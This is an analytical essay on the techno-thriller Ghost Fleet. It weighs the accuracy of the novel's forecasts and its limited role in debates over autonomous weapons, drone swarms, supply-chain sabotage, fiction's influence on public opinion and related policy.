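Novels about the next war have a poor record as forecasts. In The National Interest's *Don't Let "War With China" Fiction Scare You*, David Axe notes that neither Hackett's world war nor Clancy's ever happened, and that Clancy imagined a 9/11-style attack inspired by Japanese industrialists. Axe thinks these writers borrow from recent headlines and misread the larger trends. Air University's review of *Ghost Fleet* mentions an exception, Hector Bywater's 1925 novel *The Great Pacific War*. It was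 remarkably accurate about the war that Japan and the United States later fought, though people remember Bywater partly because he was right.

In a 2022 interview published by Useful Fiction, Singer said that he and Cole posted matches between the novel and the news under the hashtag #ghostfleet "almost daily". This frequency is less impressive than it sounds, because a novel built from technologies already in development is bound to resemble the news often.

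In 2025 Singer and Cole gave three examples of "Ghost Fleet moments", the first of which was deepening military ties between China and Russia. The novel got the general direction right. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the two countries, along with Iran and North Korea, as "increasingly aligned adversaries". But "deepening" has no threshold, and China and Russia were already holding joint naval exercises in 2012. In the novel the two countries fight the United States together, which has not happened.

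Another example was an eccentric, space-obsessed billionaire who inserts himself into US national security. Singer and Cole presumably mean Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX launches American military satellites. The novel anticipated this type of person fairly well but got the specifics wrong, since its billionaire made his money in biotechnology and sends private soldiers to capture a Chinese space station. The description is loose enough that it's hard to say how much credit Singer and Cole should get.

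The last example, the Navy's railgun "being retired too early", is the strangest one to count as a success. The novel's railgun works and helps to win the war, but the Navy never tested its real prototype at sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* records that the Navy's 2022 budget proposed suspending the work and requested no research money for it. TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* explains that railguns need a lot of power and cooling, and that repeated firing wears out the barrel. The real *Zumwalt* is getting hypersonic missiles instead, and Peck (2026), in *US Navy 2 years behind on hypersonic missile installation on Zumwalt destroyers*, reports that this refit is late.

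The Navy has not entirely abandoned the railgun. It fired the prototype again over three days in February 2025, on land in New Mexico, although TWZ could not establish whether the purpose was to develop the gun or only to launch objects at high speed. That December, President Trump announced a new class of battleships with railguns. Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's mock-up had a 32-megajoule gun on the bow. In 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) still listed a railgun among the ship's likely weapons, according to WorkBoat. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* puts the cost of 15 ships at about $275 billion.

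Congress may not pay for the Trump-class battleships. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes bipartisan opposition that was growing even before the Democrats won the November midterms, and Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships* (2026) reported on 22 November that the Senate was moving to cut the early funding. The United States has a prototype and a plan for a ship, but no railgun in service, so the novel's forecast has not come true so far. Whether the Navy gave up on railguns too early is a matter of opinion, but Singer and Cole can point to Japan, which has since fired one from a ship at a real target vessel.

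Singer and Cole's best prediction was that rivalry with China would replace counterterrorism as Washington's main concern, as it did. Jacobsen notes that as late as 2015 the US security strategy welcomed China's rise. Singer and Cole were also right to worry about Chinese hacking, and they cite the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns against American networks. That was a safer prediction, since Cole had helped report the theft of F-35 data years earlier. There is no public evidence that anyone has planted a dormant kill switch in the jet's chips.

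Several of the novel's larger political events have not happened. The Communist Party still rules China, NATO still exists and Scotland is still part of the United Kingdom. It would be harsh to call all of these misses, because the story is set at an unspecified time in the near future. Prabowo's reading gives 2030 as the date for Indonesia's collapse, which has not yet arrived. But a prediction with no date can never be proved wrong, because the event could still happen. The 2025 interviewer asked Singer and Cole which of their predictions had not turned out as they expected. They named none, though they said they would now include far more about information warfare and political division inside America.

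## What the novel contributes to the debate on autonomous weapons

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general who teaches law at Duke University, wrote in *A Techno-Thriller That's Not Just for the Beach in August* (2015) that the dominant technologies in *Ghost Fleet* are "unquestionably drones and autonomous weapons systems". He thought the novel left out much of the argument about these weapons.

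Autonomous weapons and drone swarms are different things, though people often confuse them. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many military drones aren't autonomous in this sense, because a remote operator watches a video feed and decides when to fire. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that each doesn't need its own operator to steer it. A swarm could plan its own flight paths while a person still chooses the targets.

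Whether a human pilots a drone matters because the main objections to autonomous weapons concern the choice of target. Critics say that a machine may attack the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible when it does, and that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill anyone. These objections are much weaker against a drone with a human pilot.

### Who controls the machines in the novel

It is hard to say how much of the fighting in *Ghost Fleet* is autonomous by this definition. *Imagining the Third World War* (Coker, 2015) describes a drone firing the missile that destroys an F-35 in the opening attack, but the word "drone" leaves open who picked the target. Dunlap counts the combat vehicles that roll off a freighter in Hawaii among the drones and autonomous weapons, but doesn't explain what they do on their own. Jacobsen lists drone swarms and uncrewed underwater systems among the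 novel's technologies, but a human could be choosing the targets for either.

The novel's clearest example of a system acting on its own is the malware in the Defense Intelligence Agency's network, which spreads without further instructions. Few people would call it an autonomous weapon, though, because it doesn't select people to kill.

Other systems mostly advise their users. Soldiers on both sides wear "viz" glasses that show them information about whatever they are looking at. The *Zumwalt* is a less clear case because, as Coker notes, the destroyer runs on six million lines of code, so its crew could hardly sail or fight without software. But people in its Ship Mission Center make the decisions that drive much of the action late in the novel. The software seems to inform and carry out those decisions, while the officers stay in charge.

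People also start the war, and the government's reasoning is fairly old-fashioned. Julie Carpenter, who has studied how bomb-disposal technicians relate to their robots, reviewed the novel for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in May 2016 under the title *Shaping the Future of War: The Important Questions*. In her account of the plot, the gas discovery gives the Directorate enough economic leverage to act without fearing American sanctions.

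"Autonomous war" is therefore a poor description of *Ghost Fleet*. If a human operator steered every drone in the novel, China could still blind the satellites, cripple the F-35s and occupy Hawaii.

In the novel, machines fail mainly because somebody has tampered with them. Coker explains that malicious code in the F-35's corrupted parts makes a system for evading missiles attract them instead. Having a human pilot doesn't save the jet. Unlike the machines in *The Terminator*, which have aims of their own and are trying to exterminate humanity, the F-35 is running code that an enemy wrote.

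These dangers need different remedies. A machine's makers have to train and test it better, and make sure that someone can stop it, in case it pursues the wrong aims. Guarding against sabotage means inspecting the parts, securing the networks and keeping a backup that doesn't rely on either. The two problems can overlap, because an enemy could also corrupt an autonomous weapon, and the results might be worse if nobody were checking each shot.

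Others shared Singer and Cole's worry about sabotage. Coker describes a 2013 Pentagon wargame about a war with China seven years in the future. In the game, the Navy discovered that viruses had been in its aircraft carriers' computers for months, and the crews had to launch planes manually, as they had in 1942.

### More drones, or less trust in them?

The novel's opening provides a good argument for the Pentagon to buy thousands of uncrewed vehicles. The United States loses almost all of its Pacific Fleet because so much of its strength is in large crewed ships that take years to replace. A thousand cheap drones would be harder for an enemy to find and hit, and no sailors would die when one was hit. Singer and Cole similarly said in 2025 that the US military still regards its major older systems as "apex predators", although its opponents have learned to turn them into "prey" with drones,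 data and AI.

The loss of the satellites in the novel supports the case for autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a radio link to its operator, and over the Pacific that link usually runs through a satellite. After Chinese lasers disable the satellites, much of a remotely piloted fleet would be useless, but a drone that could find its own targets might keep fighting. The ability to operate without a link is one of the main military arguments for autonomous weapons, and the jamming of drones in Ukraine has made it more persuasive.

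But the same chapters also support the case for relying less on advanced machines. The Americans have to bring back old ships and recycle old microchips because they can't trust the new ones. The sabotage also affects civilians, and Coker mentions smart refrigerators and self-cleaning toilets that stop working. He concludes that networking has created "a historically unprecedented degree of vulnerability". Drones that can operate without satellites still need chips, and a sabotaged chip could disable every drone of the same design.

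Suppose the Navy sends out 1,000 drones and the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of shooting down each one, independently of the others. The Navy should expect to lose about 200, and the chance of losing even 300 is practically zero. Now suppose the enemy can't shoot down any drones, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it has corrupted a type of chip that all the drones use. The expected loss is still 200, but the Navy now has a one-in-five chance of losing every drone at once.

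Having many drones therefore protects a fleet against missiles but not against a flaw they all share. The Navy could buy several designs with chips from different suppliers, but this would cost more, and the Navy wanted drones largely because they were cheap.

Dunlap doubts the warning's premise that China could infect virtually every chip it made without a technologically advanced United States noticing. This is a good objection to the plot, but the more general warning can still hold, because an enemy might need to corrupt only one component if enough weapons used it.

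On the novel's web page, Singer writes that winning the war will take a mix of old lessons and new weapons. This is sensible, but too general to help the Navy decide how many drones to buy.

Jacobsen warns that both arguments could start from a false picture of what the technology can do. He writes that cyber weapons and autonomy have a "magical quality" in all three of the war novels he reviewed, which he calls "deeply misleading". By "autonomy magic" he means that the machines achieve far more than real ones will in the near future. The phrase refers most directly to Mick Ryan's *White Sun War*, though he says that its predecessors have the same fault. He gives no example of an autonomous system in *Ghost Fleet* that works too well, so the charge is less well supported for that novel.

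Real drones run out of power, lose their way when GPS fails, and mistake decoys or civilian vehicles for targets. If a novel's machines fail only when an enemy has sabotaged them, readers may conclude that chips free of tampering would make them reliable. Neither Dunlap nor Coker mentions a drone in *Ghost Fleet* that attacks the wrong target through an ordinary error. Such errors are a large part of the real debate.

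Jacobsen wrote in 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so some of what looked like magic may now seem more plausible. But better software won't give a small drone unlimited range or stop an enemy from trying to deceive it.

The novel's biggest omission is the debate over whether to allow autonomous weapons at all. Dunlap complains that Singer and Cole never consider whether the campaign to ban them might succeed. He does not support a ban himself. He says that many experts expect autonomous systems to protect civilians better than human soldiers do, and he doubts that a China willing to launch a surprise cyberattack would respect a treaty. Either point could have made a good scene, such as one in which a Chinese officer must use a banned weapon or lose a battle. Instead, both sides mostly obey the laws of war, which surprised Dunlap.

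### Singer and Cole's later treatment of AI

Singer and Cole paid more attention to AI in their later work. Cole's short story "Automated Valor" (2018) depicts soldiers fighting alongside autonomous machines. In *Burn-In* (2020), the FBI agent Lara Keegan has to test a robot partner called TAMS while a terrorist attacks Washington through the computer systems that run the city. The title is an engineering term for running new equipment hard enough to expose its faults before anyone depends on it.

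Keegan's assignment in *Burn-In* raises the question of how much a person should trust a machine that nobody has sabotaged, a question *Ghost Fleet* mostly avoids. But the main threat in *Burn-In* is still a human who exploits connected systems, and Singer and Cole are at least as interested in what automation does to jobs.

By 2025 Singer and Cole worried most about overconfidence in AI. They compared some AI enthusiasts to the 1990s believers in a "revolution in military affairs", who had thought that sensors and networks would solve the old problems of combat. They objected in particular to the idea that AI could lift the "fog of war". They said that AI systems have built-in flaws in the quality of their data, the conclusions they reach and how they share information, and that America's adversaries are already developing ways to exploit these flaws.

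To corrupt the F-35 in *Ghost Fleet*, China has to get bad chips into the aircraft years in advance. To mislead an AI system that identifies targets, an enemy might only have to learn what confuses it and show that to its camera. Inspecting the supply chain wouldn't prevent this. A commander who believed that AI had removed the fog of war might also be slower to notice the deception than one who expected to be confused.

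### Whether fiction shapes opinion on "killer robots"

Many people in the debate assume that fiction has shaped it. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as saying that he is continually struck by the influence of the *Terminator* films. He wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if science fiction hadn't prepared them to. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking".

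The political scientist Charli Carpenter has tested this idea more carefully than most. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates and attended key events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. This was a good way to learn how campaigners use science fiction, but it couldn't show whether their references change the public's mind.

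Surveys are better suited than the novel to measuring public opinion on autonomous weapons. In a post for the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter reported that Americans' support for the idea of a campaign to ban the weapons didn't change when the question called them "killer robots" instead of "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

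Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran a survey experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so that Young and Carpenter could see whether thinking about science fiction first made people more hostile to the weapons. They also tested whether the label "killer robots" made a difference.

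Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was even stronger if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter found this effect only among the most dedicated fans. When asked to explain their views, few respondents mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

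The experiment is good evidence against the claim that campaigners frighten the public just by saying "killer robots". It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films. Young and Carpenter could decide at random who got the reminder, but not who had spent years watching science fiction, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films with machine villains. They also could not find a comparison group that had never heard of the Terminator. If the films have made nearly all Americans a little more afraid, a reminder just before the survey might not make them any more so.

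Question wording can still matter in other ways. Support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary, according to Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter. This seems more relevant to *Ghost Fleet* than the label does, because a story in which America is losing a war could make almost any weapon seem necessary. Nobody appears to have tested the novel's effect on readers, and its intended readers are officers and officials, who may not react as the public does.

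### The comparison with Slaughterbots

A better example of fiction made for this debate is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. In it, tiny drones use face recognition to find particular people, including politicians and student activists, and kill them with small explosive charges. It ends with Russell appealing for action against such weapons.

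Unlike *Ghost Fleet*, the film *Slaughterbots* depends on autonomous weapons for its plot, because nobody could hire enough pilots to hunt down thousands of people one by one. *Slaughterbots* therefore makes a specific argument about autonomy, that it could let a small group kill on a scale that once required an army.

Scharre answered the film a month later in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, with *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that the basic technology was real, but said the film also relied on four assumptions that ranged from questionable to fanciful: that governments will mass-produce these drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there will be no effective defence, that terrorists will get hold of military-grade weapons, and that they will be able to organise huge coordinated attacks. Russell and three colleagues published a reply defending the film.

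Scharre's objection resembles Eric Murphy's objection to the improbable plot of *Ghost Fleet*, since both stories combine real technology with a series of doubtful human decisions. But someone campaigning for a treaty can answer it better than a military planner can, by saying that governments haven't yet mass-produced these weapons and that the treaty is meant to stop them from doing so.

Disarmament groups have their own reasons to be wary of fiction. Project Ploughshares' *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* points out that people often use the *Terminator* scenario to dismiss serious questions about human control. The Canadian group also quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who worries that science fiction about war encourages people to think the fiction is grounded in science. *Ghost Fleet* seems especially likely to have this effect because of its endnotes. A review of *Burn-In*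 in Strategic Studies Quarterly, an Air University journal, even called *Ghost Fleet* "a seminal work of nonfiction", presumably by mistake.

### How far the novel has entered the debate

*Ghost Fleet* has few documented uses in the debate over autonomous weapons, and most are book reviews. Dunlap's is the clearest, because he used the novel to raise doubts about a ban. The long reference list in Charli Carpenter's 2016 article includes Singer's nonfiction book *Wired for War* but not *Ghost Fleet*. Some of her research may predate the novel, but she evidently found Singer's earlier book more useful.

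Other links between the novel and policy are only resemblances. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. A reader of *Ghost Fleet* might well have approved of the plan, but the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's navy were reason enough for it without the novel.

The novel has also had little influence on the diplomacy over autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group had a mandate to finish its work on a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

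In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest joint statement on the issue by the United States and China, but it doesn't cover conventional weapons, such as the drones in *Ghost Fleet*.

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve some weapons. The 2012 version also requires designers to guard against failures. Its list of possible causes includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, the central fear in *Ghost Fleet*, which came out three years later.
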